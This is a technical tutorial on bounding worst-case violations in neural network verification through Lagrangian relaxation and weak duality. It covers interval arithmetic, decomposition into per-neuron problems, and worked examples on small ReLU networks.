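# Lagrangian relaxation for neural network verification, with bounds that are valid at every step

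## What has to be proved and why an upper bound is enough

Neural network verification means proving that no input in a given set makes a trained network's output break a stated rule. Ordinary testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs and counts the mistakes. The number of possible inputs is effectively infinite, as Liu, Strong and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2020), so a network can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, known as adversarial perturbations, often cause such failures.

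Lagrangian relaxation is a general technique for bounding the optimum of a hard optimisation problem. It replaces some of the constraints with penalties for violating them, each weighted by a multiplier. The resulting problem is easier, and its optimum bounds the original one. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) applied the technique to neural networks to compute an upper bound on how badly the network can break the rule.

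### The network and the rule

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Write $x^0$ for the input and $x^L$ for the output. For $l = 0, \dots, L-1$, each layer computes

$$z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \qquad x^{l+1} = h^l(z^l).$$

The matrix $W^l$ holds the weights and the vector $b^l$ holds the biases. The activation function $h^l$ usually acts on each entry separately. The most common choice is the ReLU, $\max(z, 0)$; the sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped alternatives. Training fixes the weights and biases before verification starts, so only the input can vary.

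Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, one layer of three ReLUs, an output layer that leaves its values unchanged, and no biases:

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + \max(x_2, 0) - \max(-x_2, 0)$. The last two terms add up to $x_2$, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs.

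A specification is the rule to be proved: for every input in a set $\mathcal{S}_{in}$, the output stays in a set $\mathcal{S}_{out}$. Nobody can write down the exact condition for a picture to show a dog, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness is much easier to state. Take an image $x^{nom}$ with true label $i$, and let every pixel change by at most $\epsilon$:

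$$\mathcal{S}_{in} = \{x^0 : \|x^0 - x^{nom}\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. For a wrong label $j$, the rule is that its score never exceeds the score of the correct label $i$, or $x^L_j - x^L_i \le 0$ for every allowed image. In the general form $c \cdot x^L + d \le 0$, this means $c_j = 1$, $c_i = -1$, all other entries of $c$ are zero, and $d = 0$. This rule allows a tie between the two scores, but if the maximum of $x^L_j - x^L_i$ is strictly below zero, ties are excluded as well. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such rules per image, and a verifier can treat each one separately. Many other input sets and specifications fit the same form.

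### The worst violation as an optimum

The number $c \cdot x^L + d$ is the violation. It is positive exactly when an output breaks the rule, so the rule holds if the largest violation over all allowed inputs is at most zero. Dvijotham and colleagues write the search for that largest value as

$$\begin{aligned} \max_{x^0,\dots,x^L,\; z^0,\dots,z^{L-1}} \quad & c \cdot x^L + d \\ \text{subject to} \quad & z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \quad l = 0,\dots,L-1, \\ & x^{l+1} = h^l(z^l), \quad l = 0,\dots,L-1, \\ & x^0 \in \mathcal{S}_{in}. \end{aligned}$$

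The input already determines every other variable, but they are all listed so that each layer's computation appears as its own constraint. A relaxation can then loosen the constraints one at a time.

The objective and the equations for $z^l$ are linear, but the activation equations make the feasible set nonconvex. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU contains $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0, 0.5)$, because the ReLU of 0 is 0. Because of this nonconvexity, a method that starts from some image and repeatedly increases the objective can stop at a local maximum well below the global one.

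The problem is also NP-hard, which means that an algorithm solving every instance in polynomial time would give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems, for which nobody has found one in decades of trying. Katz and colleagues published the result for ReLU networks in *Reluplex* (2017), but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired them and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that verifying networks of that shape is coNP-hard for any input set that contains an open set. (The class is coNP because "the rule holds" is the complement of "some input breaks it".) Choosing a simpler region of inputs therefore doesn't make verification easy in general.

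The 2018 paper's argument is weaker for sigmoid networks. Its appendix notes that verifying a network with one hidden sigmoid layer is an instance of sigmoidal programming, which Udell and Boyd (2014) proved NP-hard in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*. This does not establish that verifying such networks is NP-hard, because an NP-hard class can contain easy problems. Udell and Boyd's reduction relies on arbitrary linear equations and on the quadratic $x(x-1)$, which their broad definition counts as sigmoidal. A sigmoid network on a box of inputs does not directly provide either. The ReLU results do not depend on this argument.

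This hardness result applies to the worst case, and it rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P differs from NP, which is still an open question (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

The repaired proof also illustrates what makes exact verification slow. If we know whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, every activation equation becomes linear, and for a box of inputs the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The hard part is finding the right pattern of signs. Fifty ReLUs whose inputs can take either sign allow about $10^{15}$ patterns, and an exact method may have to rule out a large share of them.

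### What a bound can settle

An upper bound on the worst violation can prove the rule without the exact maximum. Let $p^*$ be the true worst violation, and suppose a faster computation returns a number $U \ge p^*$. If $U$ is below zero, then so is $p^*$, and no allowed input breaks the rule. (With the rule written as $c \cdot x^L + d \le 0$, a bound of exactly zero also suffices.) If $U$ is above zero, the rule may be false, or it may be true and $U$ too loose to prove it.

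An attack gives a lower bound on $p^*$ by searching for an allowed input with a large violation, typically by following gradients. The input it finds has some violation $v$, and $v \le p^*$ because $p^*$ is the maximum violation over all allowed inputs. If $v$ is positive, the input is a counterexample that disproves the rule. If $v$ is negative, a better search might still find a counterexample. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, can miss the worst input in practice, and *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives an example showing why.

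In the small network above, suppose both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$ and the rule is that the output never exceeds 2.5, so $c = 1$ and $d = -2.5$. The largest possible output is 1, so the worst violation is $-1.5$ and the rule holds. An attack that stops at the input $(0.5, 0.2)$ gives a violation of $-2$, which is correct for that input but does not bound the violation at other inputs.

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. The adversarial error rate is the share of test images for which some allowed perturbation changes the label. Computing it exactly would mean solving the hard problem for every image, so Dvijotham and colleagues bound it from both sides. The share of images on which an attack succeeds is a lower bound, and the share that the verifier fails to prove safe is an upper bound.

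A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved, and incomplete if it may fail to prove a true one. Under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, a complete verifier never answers "unknown", and it answers "violated" only when the specification is violated. A method that relies only on upper bounds is sound if the bounds are correct, but it is generally incomplete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. An incomplete verifier's usefulness depends on how close $U$ comes to $p^*$ and how long it takes to get there.

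### Where the method came from

In 2018 the exact alternatives were solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which search through logical combinations of arithmetic constraints, and mixed-integer programs, which give each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable recording its sign. Both find the true answer for piecewise linear networks but can take exponential time. *Reluplex*, an SMT solver, handled the networks of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which were ten times larger than those earlier tools could analyse. Bounds based on duality needed less computation, but Kolter and Wong's covered only piecewise linear activations, and that of Raghunathan and colleagues covered only networks with one hidden layer. Dvijotham and colleagues, then at DeepMind, removed both restrictions. Complete verifiers built on SMT, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound still compete every year,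 according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the same choice between worst-case exponential search and relaxations that run in polynomial time but give up completeness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification is still difficult in practice for networks with more than a few million neurons.

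The 2018 paper calls its method "anytime", meaning that a user can stop the computation at any point and still have a valid bound. Many optimisation methods lack this property. For example, if a user stops a primal simplex solver partway through a linear relaxation of the same problem, the solver's current value is at or below the relaxation's maximum. That value may also be below $p^*$, and a proof that used it as an upper bound would then be invalid.

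The inequality $U \ge p^*$ is deterministic and holds at every step, with no random sampling and no probability of error. Statisticians use the phrase "anytime-valid" in a different sense, for tests and confidence intervals that keep their error rate, say 5%, however long the experimenter collects data before deciding to stop.

### Limits on each neuron by interval arithmetic

To bound the violation, the method first needs activation bounds, which are lower and upper limits on every entry of $z^l$ and $x^l$ that hold for all allowed inputs. Underlines mark the lower limits and overlines the upper ones. The simplest way to compute these bounds is interval arithmetic, which starts from the limits on the input ($x^{nom} - \epsilon$ and $x^{nom} + \epsilon$ for the image) and works forward one layer at a time.

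Consider the largest value that one entry of $z^l$ can take. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper limit, a negative weight when its input is at the lower limit. For the smallest value the roles swap. Let $[W]_+$ be the matrix $W$ with its negative entries set to zero, and $[W]_-$ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \underline{z}^l &= [W^l]_+\, \underline{x}^l + [W^l]_-\, \overline{x}^l + b^l, \\ \overline{z}^l &= [W^l]_+\, \overline{x}^l + [W^l]_-\, \underline{x}^l + b^l, \\ \underline{x}^{l+1} &= h^l(\underline{z}^l), \qquad \overline{x}^{l+1} = h^l(\overline{z}^l). \end{aligned}$$

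Formula 11b in the 2018 paper, which gives $\overline{z}^l$, mistakenly has $\underline{z}^l$ in place of $\underline{x}^l$, and any implementation should correct this. The mistake shows up at once if the two layers differ in width, because the matrix product is undefined, but if they have the same width, the code runs and can return wrong limits. For a single neuron with weight $-1$, bias 5 and an input between 0 and 1, the true range of $z$ is 4 to 5, while the uncorrected formula gives an upper limit of 1.

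The last line of the recursion applies $h^l$ to the two endpoints, which gives the right limits only if $h^l$ never decreases. Liu and colleagues state this as an assumption. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all satisfy it. GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, does not, because it falls to about $-0.17$ near $z = -0.75$ and rises back towards zero on either side. Between $z = -2$ and $z = 0$, its endpoint values are about $-0.05$ and 0, so using them as limits would wrongly exclude the lower values in between. Using the true minimum and maximum of $h^l$ over the interval fixes this.

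For the small network with inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the three entries of $z^0$ range over $[-2, 2]$, $[-1, 1]$ and $[-1, 1]$. After the ReLUs, the ranges are $[0, 2]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[0, 1]$. The output weights are 1, 1 and $-1$, so the upper limit on the output is $2 + 1 - 0 = 3$ and the lower limit is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The lower limit is exact, but the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic overshoots because it treats the neurons as independent. No input maximizes both of the first two ReLUs, since the first reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$ and the second reaches 1 only when $x_2 = 1$.

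These limits already give a crude verifier. For the rule that the output never exceeds 4, the upper bound on the violation is $3 - 4 = -1$, which proves the rule. For the rule with 2.5, the bound is $0.5$, so interval arithmetic cannot prove the rule, although it is true. Gowal and colleagues note that interval propagation is equivalent to setting all the multipliers in their Lagrangian bound to zero, so choosing better multipliers can only lower the bound.

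## Forming the Lagrangian and why every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound

Lagrangian relaxation keeps the limits that interval arithmetic puts on each neuron, but replaces each layer equation with a term in the objective equal to a multiplier times the amount by which the equation is violated. Any choice of multipliers gives a correct bound, though bad ones make it loose. Good multipliers lower the bound by leaving little to gain from violating the equations.

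A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and its output is

$$\max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0).$$

The largest output is 2. If both ReLUs have positive inputs, the output is $2x_1$. If only one does, the output equals that ReLU's input. Both values are at most 2, and the network outputs 2 at $(1, 1)$. Interval arithmetic puts each ReLU's input in $[-2, 2]$ and each ReLU's output in $[0, 2]$, so it gives an upper bound of 4.

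### The Lagrangian

The verification problem has two equations per layer. The multiplier vector $\mu^l$ belongs to $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l$ and the vector $\lambda^l$ to $x^{l+1} = h^l(z^l)$, with one entry for each scalar equation. Dvijotham and colleagues use the last activation equation to replace $x^L$ in the objective by $h^{L-1}(z^{L-1})$, so that equation needs no multiplier. Adding all the others to the objective gives the Lagrangian:

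$$\begin{aligned} \mathcal{L}(x, z; \lambda, \mu) = {} & c \cdot h^{L-1}(z^{L-1}) + d + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \mu^l \cdot (z^l - W^l x^l - b^l) \\ & + \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} \lambda^l \cdot (x^{l+1} - h^l(z^l)). \end{aligned}$$

The dual function $g(\lambda, \mu)$ is the largest value of $\mathcal{L}$ for fixed multipliers, over all $x$ and $z$ that respect the input set and the activation bounds:

$$\begin{aligned} g(\lambda, \mu) = \max_{x,\, z} \quad & \mathcal{L}(x, z; \lambda, \mu) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \underline{z}^l \le z^l \le \overline{z}^l, \quad l = 0, \dots, L-1, \\ & \underline{x}^l \le x^l \le \overline{x}^l, \quad l = 1, \dots, L-1, \\ & x^0 \in \mathcal{S}_{in}. \end{aligned}$$

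The layer equations are no longer constraints, so $x^1$ need not depend on $x^0$. We call any full list of values for $x$ and $z$ a state. A true state is one that the network produces when run on an allowed input.

The two-ReLU network fits this form with $L = 1$. The rows of $W^0$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the biases are zero, and $c = (1, 1)$ adds up the two ReLUs. Take $d = 0$ for now, so that $g$ bounds the output itself. There is no $\lambda$ to choose, and without the layer index the Lagrangian is

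$$\max(z_1, 0) + \max(z_2, 0) + \mu_1 (z_1 - x_1 - x_2) + \mu_2 (z_2 - x_1 + x_2).$$

Each multiplier sets how much the objective changes per unit of violation of its equation. With $\mu_1 = -\tfrac12$, a $z_1$ one unit above $x_1 + x_2$ worsens the objective by half a unit, and a $z_1$ one unit below improves it by half a unit. A multiplier that penalises violations in one direction always rewards violations in the other.

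### The proof

Running the network on any allowed input produces a true state, consisting of every $z^l$ and $x^l$. This state satisfies all the constraints in the definition of $g$, because the input is in $\mathcal{S}_{in}$ and the activation bounds hold for every allowed input. So the maximum in $g$ is over a set that includes this state.

At a true state every layer equation holds. Each bracket in the Lagrangian is therefore zero, and what remains is the violation $c \cdot x^L + d$, whatever the multipliers are. Together,

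$$g(\lambda, \mu) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\text{true state}; \lambda, \mu) \;=\; c \cdot x^L + d.$$

This holds for every allowed input, including the worst one, so $g(\lambda, \mu) \ge p^*$. This inequality is weak duality. The argument does not require the activation functions to be convex or continuous, or the multipliers to be well chosen.

In the two-ReLU network, the input $(0.5, 0.2)$ gives $z = (0.7, 0.3)$ and an output of 1. The Lagrangian at this true state is 1 for every $\mu$. For the same input, the activation bounds also permit $z = (2, 2)$, a false state that the network would never compute. The Lagrangian there is $4 + 1.3\mu_1 + 1.7\mu_2$, which is 4 when both multipliers are zero and 2.5 when both are $-\tfrac12$. Changing the multipliers changes the Lagrangian only at false states. Minimising $g$ lowers the highest of these values, but lowering some raises others, so it may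 be impossible to get all of them below the true maximum.

Much of the literature minimises where this account maximises. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) restates the same dual for finding a network's smallest output, so the dual function is a lower bound to be maximised. Negating both the objective and the dual function converts one form into the other. The paper also shows that there is some choice in which constraints to relax. It first replaces each activation function by its convex hull, then gives each hidden vector $z^l$ two copies and attaches multipliers to the equations that make the copies agree. Any multipliers still give a valid bound by the same two-step argument, because a true state remains feasible and its two copies are equal.

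### Why the multipliers can have any sign

When minimising $f_0(x)$, the Lagrange multiplier of an inequality $f_i(x) \le 0$ must be nonnegative, but the multiplier of an equation may be any real number (Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*). At a feasible point, the equation's term is zero whatever its multiplier. The inequality's term may not be zero, because $f_i(x)$ can be strictly negative. In that case a positive multiplier makes the term lower the objective, which keeps a lower bound valid, while a negative multiplier makes the term raise it.

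A one-variable problem shows the damage a wrong sign does. Minimise $x$ over $[-1, 1]$ subject to $x - \tfrac12 \le 0$. The answer is $-1$. With multiplier $\beta$ on the inequality, the dual function is

$$D(\beta) = \min_{-1 \le x \le 1} \; x + \beta\left(x - \tfrac12\right) = -|1 + \beta| - \tfrac{\beta}{2}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is $-1$, which is exact, and at $\beta = 1$ it is $-2.5$, which is loose but valid. At $\beta = -1$ it is $+0.5$, which is not a valid lower bound because it exceeds the true minimum of $-1$.

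Present-day verifiers have to respect this condition whenever they price inequalities. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe a component of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP. When branch and bound splits a problem into cases, each case comes with extra linear inequalities on the input, and the component uses them to tighten the limits on individual neurons. For a linear function $a \cdot x$ over a box with centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$, and one inequality $q \cdot x + r \le 0$, the lower bound is

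$$D(\beta) = (a + \beta q) \cdot \hat{x} - \sum_j |a_j + \beta q_j|\, \epsilon_j + \beta r, \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

For a fixed $\beta$, the minimum over the box has a closed form, as do the inner problems below. $D$ is piecewise linear in $\beta$, with breakpoints where some $a_j + \beta q_j$ is zero, so sorting the breakpoints is enough to find the best $\beta$ exactly. If the search gives a negative $\beta$, the algorithm replaces it with zero. A verifier that uses multipliers only for layer equations can skip that step.

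### Splitting the maximum into small problems

The maximum in $g$ runs over every neuron in the network at once, which looks no easier than the original problem. But the layer equations were the only constraints that tied one layer to another, and they are now terms of a sum. Collect the terms that contain each variable:

$$\begin{aligned} g(\lambda, \mu) = {} & d - \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \mu^l \cdot b^l \;+\; \max_{x^0 \in \mathcal{S}_{in}} \left(-(W^0)^\top \mu^0\right) \cdot x^0 \\ & + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \; \max_{\underline{x}^l \le x^l \le \overline{x}^l} \left(\lambda^{l-1} - (W^l)^\top \mu^l\right) \cdot x^l \\ & + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \sum_k \; \max_{\underline{z}^l_k \le z^l_k \le \overline{z}^l_k} \left[\mu^l_k z^l_k - \lambda^l_k h^l_k(z^l_k)\right], \qquad \lambda^{L-1} = -c. \end{aligned}$$

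The convention $\lambda^{L-1} = -c$ is purely notational. The last activation enters the objective as $+\,c \cdot h^{L-1}(z^{L-1})$, and writing $c$ as $-\lambda^{L-1}$ gives the last layer the same formula as the others. The specification fixes $c$, so an optimiser must not update $\lambda^{L-1}$.

Maximizing each term separately does not loosen the bound. The terms share no variables and no constraint links them, so the maximum of their sum equals the sum of their maxima. All the looseness comes from dropping the layer equations.

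The problem over the input set is linear in $x^0$. Dvijotham and colleagues assume that linear functions are easy to maximise over $\mathcal{S}_{in}$, and a box is the simplest case.

For each hidden vector $x^l$, we also maximize a linear objective over a box, with coefficients $v = \lambda^{l-1} - (W^l)^\top \mu^l$. We set each entry of $x^l$ to its upper limit where the matching entry of $v$ is positive and to its lower limit where it is negative. The maximum is $[v]_+ \cdot \overline{x}^l + [v]_- \cdot \underline{x}^l$, where $[v]_+$ and $[v]_-$ are the positive and negative parts of $v$, as in interval arithmetic.

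That leaves one scalar problem per neuron, which is to maximise $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ over an interval. This is the only place where the activation function appears, so supporting a new activation means solving one new problem in one variable. For a ReLU the function is linear on each side of zero, and its maximum is at one of the two limits or at zero if the interval contains it. (Max-pooling combines several neurons, so its inner problem has several variables.)

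Fifty ReLUs of undetermined sign gave about $10^{15}$ patterns in the exact problem. Fixing the multipliers splits this into fifty separate problems with three candidate values each, or 150 evaluations. The remaining computation is one multiplication by $(W^l)^\top$ per layer, similar to the backward pass used in training.

### The dual function of the two-ReLU network

Here $\lambda^0 = -c = (-1, -1)$, so neuron $k$ contributes the maximum of $\mu_k z_k + \max(z_k, 0)$ over $[-2, 2]$. The candidates $z_k = -2$, 0 and 2 have the values $-2\mu_k$, 0 and $2\mu_k + 2$. The input problem has coefficients $-(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$ for $x_1$ and $-(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$ for $x_2$, and since each input can be $-1$ or 1, its maximum is the sum of their absolute values. So

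$$g(\mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \max(-2\mu_k,\; 0,\; 2\mu_k + 2) + |\mu_1 + \mu_2| + |\mu_1 - \mu_2|.$$

Some values with the two multipliers equal:

| $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ | Each neuron | Inputs | $g(\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

All five are upper bounds on the true maximum of 2. With multipliers of zero, violating the equations carries no penalty, so the maximum has both $z_k = 2$ and $g$ is the interval bound of 4. With multipliers of $-1$, the reward for violating the equations in the other direction dominates. One maximising state has input $(1, 0)$ and $z = (-2, -2)$, although the network would compute $z = (1, 1)$ for that input. Both ReLUs output zero, but each equation is off by $-3$, which contributes 3 when multiplied by $-1$, for a total of 6.

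The smallest value of $g$ is 3. Each neuron's maximum is at least $\mu_k + \tfrac32$ (a quarter of its first candidate plus three quarters of its third), and $|\mu_1 + \mu_2| \ge -(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$, so the sum is at least 3. The standard linear programming relaxation also gives 3 for this network, which is not a coincidence.

The rule that the output is at most 3.5 sets $d = -3.5$ and lowers every value of $g$ by 3.5. Interval arithmetic then gives a bound of $+0.5$ on the violation, which doesn't prove the rule. If an optimiser moves the multiplier from zero to $-0.25$, the bound falls to exactly 0, which is enough. At $-0.3$ the bound is $-0.1$, and the optimiser can stop there with a complete proof, well before the minimum at $-0.5$. The rule that the output is at most 2.5 is also true, with a margin of 0.5, but the bound on its violation never falls below $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, so optimising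 these multipliers further can't prove it. That requires changing the relaxation, for example by tightening the activation bounds or splitting the problem into cases.

The network has no hidden vector $x^l$ in this form, because $c$ does the final addition. Writing the addition as a separate layer, with $W^1 = (1, 1)$ and a final activation that leaves $z^1$ unchanged, adds three multipliers, $\mu^1$ and the two entries of $\lambda^0$. With all three at $-1$, the terms they add cancel, and $g$ is the same function as before. Suppose instead that $\mu^1 = -\tfrac12$, while $\lambda^0$ stays at $-1$ and $\mu^0$ at $-\tfrac12$. Each hidden entry then has the coefficient $-1 + \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12$, so its term is largest at the entry's lower limit of 0, where it contributes nothing. The output neuron contributes $(-\tfrac12 + 1)\, z^1$, which is at most 2 because $z^1$ is between 0 and 4. The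 bound is still valid, but it is 5 instead of 3, which shows that the multipliers of neighbouring layers have to be chosen together for the bound to be tight.

### Why the dual function is convex

For a fixed state, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers: a constant plus a weighted sum, where each weight is the amount by which the state violates the corresponding equation. The dual function is the maximum of these linear functions over all permitted states, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The ReLU or sigmoid affects only the constants and weights, so its shape does not affect convexity. Boyd and Vandenberghe state that, in general, the dual problem is convex even when the original problem is not.

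Along the line $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = t$, the dual function of the two-ReLU network is $-6t$ for $t \le -\tfrac12$, $2t + 4$ for $-\tfrac12 \le t \le 0$, and $6t + 4$ for $t \ge 0$. The slopes increase from left to right, as convexity requires. The function has no gradient at the kinks $t = -\tfrac12$ and $t = 0$, so optimisers use subgradients instead.

Because $g$ is convex, it has no local minimum above its global one. The original problem has no such guarantee, even at this size. If a gradient attack starts from the input $(-0.5, 0)$, both ReLUs have inputs of $-0.5$ and are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at an output of 0, although 2 is attainable. A suitable method for minimising $g$ reaches 3 from any starting point. Convexity of $g$ does not guarantee that this minimum equals $p^*$. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that strong duality usually holds for convex problems but not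 in general, and here the gap is 1.

In earlier work, the dual problem was either nonconvex or restricted the choice of multipliers. According to Dvijotham and colleagues, the dual that Kolter and Wong derived from a linear program had constraints on its variables. Kolter and Wong removed the constraints by computing the variables with a backward pass through the network, which suited training but made finding the best bound a nonconvex problem.

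### What the activation bounds do

The activation bounds are redundant in the original problem, since true states satisfy them anyway, but they matter a great deal in the relaxed problem. Without them, the term for neuron $k$ of the two-ReLU network would be the maximum of $\mu_k z_k + \max(z_k, 0)$ over all real $z_k$. This maximum is finite only if $\mu_k \ge 0$, which keeps the expression bounded above as $z_k \to -\infty$, and $\mu_k \le -1$, which does the same as $z_k \to +\infty$. No multiplier satisfies both conditions, so $g$ would be infinite everywhere, which is a valid but useless bound.

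It also matters that the limits stay inside the inner problems as constraints and do not get multipliers of their own. In the duality chapter of an older set of slides for *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe work this out for a linear program: minimise $c \cdot x$ subject to $Ax = b$ and $-1 \le x \le 1$. If the limits get multipliers, the dual variables have to satisfy a system of linear equations exactly and some of them must be nonnegative. If the limits stay in the inner problem, the dual function is

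$$-b \cdot \nu - \|A^\top \nu + c\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values, and $\nu$ is free. The terms $|\mu_1 + \mu_2| + |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$ in the two-ReLU example arise in the same way. For an optimiser the difference is practical. Dual variables that satisfy the equations only approximately certify no finite bound until something repairs them, whereas free multipliers always do.

Looser limits weaken the bound without invalidating it. If the only known limits on $z_1$ and $z_2$ were $[-3, 3]$, the best value of $g$ would be 4 instead of 3. Tighter limits are therefore worth some extra computation. One option is to run the dual method on the part of the network that ends at a given neuron, with that neuron's value as the objective. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that such a run can also stop at any time and still return correct limits. However, this approach needs two runs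 for every hidden neuron. As De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, most verifiers compute the limits with a fast propagation method and use the more computationally demanding relaxation only for the network's output.

### The two premises

Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, provided that the activation bounds contain every true state and the number reported for $g$ is at least the sum of the inner maxima.

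Suppose a bug sets the upper limit on $z_1$ and $z_2$ to 0.5 instead of 2. With multipliers of zero, $g$ is 1, but the input $(1, 1)$ produces an output of 2, so the bound is wrong. The proof fails at its first step because this input has $z = (2, 0)$, which is outside the limits, so the maximum excludes it. The later computation would not reveal the mistake, and more optimisation would only lower the false bound.

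The second condition fails when a program solves an inner problem by local search. At $\mu_k = -\tfrac14$, each neuron of the example maximises $-\tfrac14 z_k + \max(z_k, 0)$ over $[-2, 2]$. The maximum is 1.5, at $z_k = 2$. Gradient ascent from a negative starting point moves left and stops at $z_k = -2$, where the value is 0.5. If this happens for both neurons, the program would report $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$ as an upper bound, although the output can reach 2.

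Overestimating an inner maximum loosens the bound but keeps it valid. If an activation function has no convenient formula for its inner maximum, Dvijotham and colleagues suggest maximising $\mu z$ and $-\lambda h(z)$ separately and adding the results. For the neuron above, this gives $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$ instead of the exact 1.5, and a total bound of 5.5 instead of 3.5. Dividing the interval into short enough pieces, bounding each piece this way and taking the largest result brings the estimate as close to the exact maximum as desired.

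An optimiser needs reliable inner maxima only at the steps whose bound will be used. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, extend the method to networks with random weights or inputs, where the inner problems are harder. They allow approximate solutions during the search, so long as these indicate roughly which way to move the multipliers. The final evaluation must then return the exact value of $g$ or an upper bound on it. Such a run is anytime-valid only in the sense that it can stop at any step and carry out one careful evaluation there, since the running values may be too low. The first premise can also need more care in their setting. If a network's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, its activations have no finite limits that hold with certainty, so Berrada and colleagues use limits that hold with high probability.

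Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic can break either premise in real software, but the mathematics asks for nothing beyond these two.

### Stopping early, compared with a linear program

An optimiser produces a sequence of dual iterates, and $g \ge p^*$ holds at each one. The value of $g$ need not fall at every step. In the two-ReLU example, a first step from 0 to $-1$ would raise $g$ from 4 to 6. Both numbers are valid bounds, so the program can keep the lowest one found so far.

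A primal solver for a linear program approaches the optimum from below, so the values it reaches before finishing are not upper bounds. For a ReLU network, the program replaces each ReLU's graph with a triangle that contains it. In the two-ReLU network, setting every variable to zero satisfies all the constraints and gives an objective of 0. Later points can have any value up to the optimum of 3. If the solver stops at a point with value 1, this does not prove that the output never exceeds 1.

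The unfinished value is not a valid lower bound on $p^*$ either, because it is a lower bound on the optimum of the relaxation, which is above $p^*$. Here, a point with value 2.5 satisfies the linear program's constraints, but no input produces an output of 2.5. To get a valid lower bound from such a point, one has to run the real network on its input part. De Palma and colleagues describe verifiers that do this alongside computing the bound from the relaxation.

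According to Bunel and colleagues, most standard linear programming relaxations return a valid bound only if the solver reaches the optimum. They name the dual simplex method as an exception. It keeps a valid set of dual variables throughout, so it can stop early, but each iteration takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues tried it with the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten dual simplex iterations per problem. A round took 2.47 seconds, compared with 0.0028 seconds for their own method, which adjusts one multiplier at a time on a graphics processor. The two had similar average errors.

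The bound is valid however the multipliers are found, so an optimiser is not necessary. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained a second neural network to output the multipliers. For each training image, this verifier network takes the classifier's activations and the correct label as input and returns a full set of multipliers in a single forward pass. The two networks train together on a loss that combines classification error with the resulting bound. The verifier network's multipliers are only approximately right, which makes the bound looser but still valid. According to the paper, a neural network could not supply multipliers that had to be optimal or had to satisfy equations exactly, as in Kolter and Wong's dual. Any set of multipliers that gives a bound below zero is a certificate. Anyone with the classifier, the input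 set and correct activation bounds can confirm the proof by evaluating $g$ once.

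## Solving the inner problem for each activation function

The dual function contains one scalar problem per neuron, and the total bound is valid only if a program never reports less than the true maximum of each. For a single neuron, write $y$ for its input $z^l_k$ and $[\ell, u]$ for the activation bounds on it. The problem is

$$q^* = \max_{\ell \le y \le u} q(y), \qquad q(y) = \mu y - \lambda h(y).$$

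The maximum lies at one of the two ends of the interval, at a kink of $h$, or at a stationary point, where $q'(y) = 0$. If $\lambda \ne 0$, a stationary point satisfies $h'(y) = m$ with $m = \mu/\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0$, $q$ is linear and we only need to check the ends. So whenever we can solve $h'(y) = m$, we can find the exact maximum by evaluating $q$ at a short list of points. Adding other points from the interval to the list doesn't change the result, but missing a candidate can make the result too low and the bound invalid.

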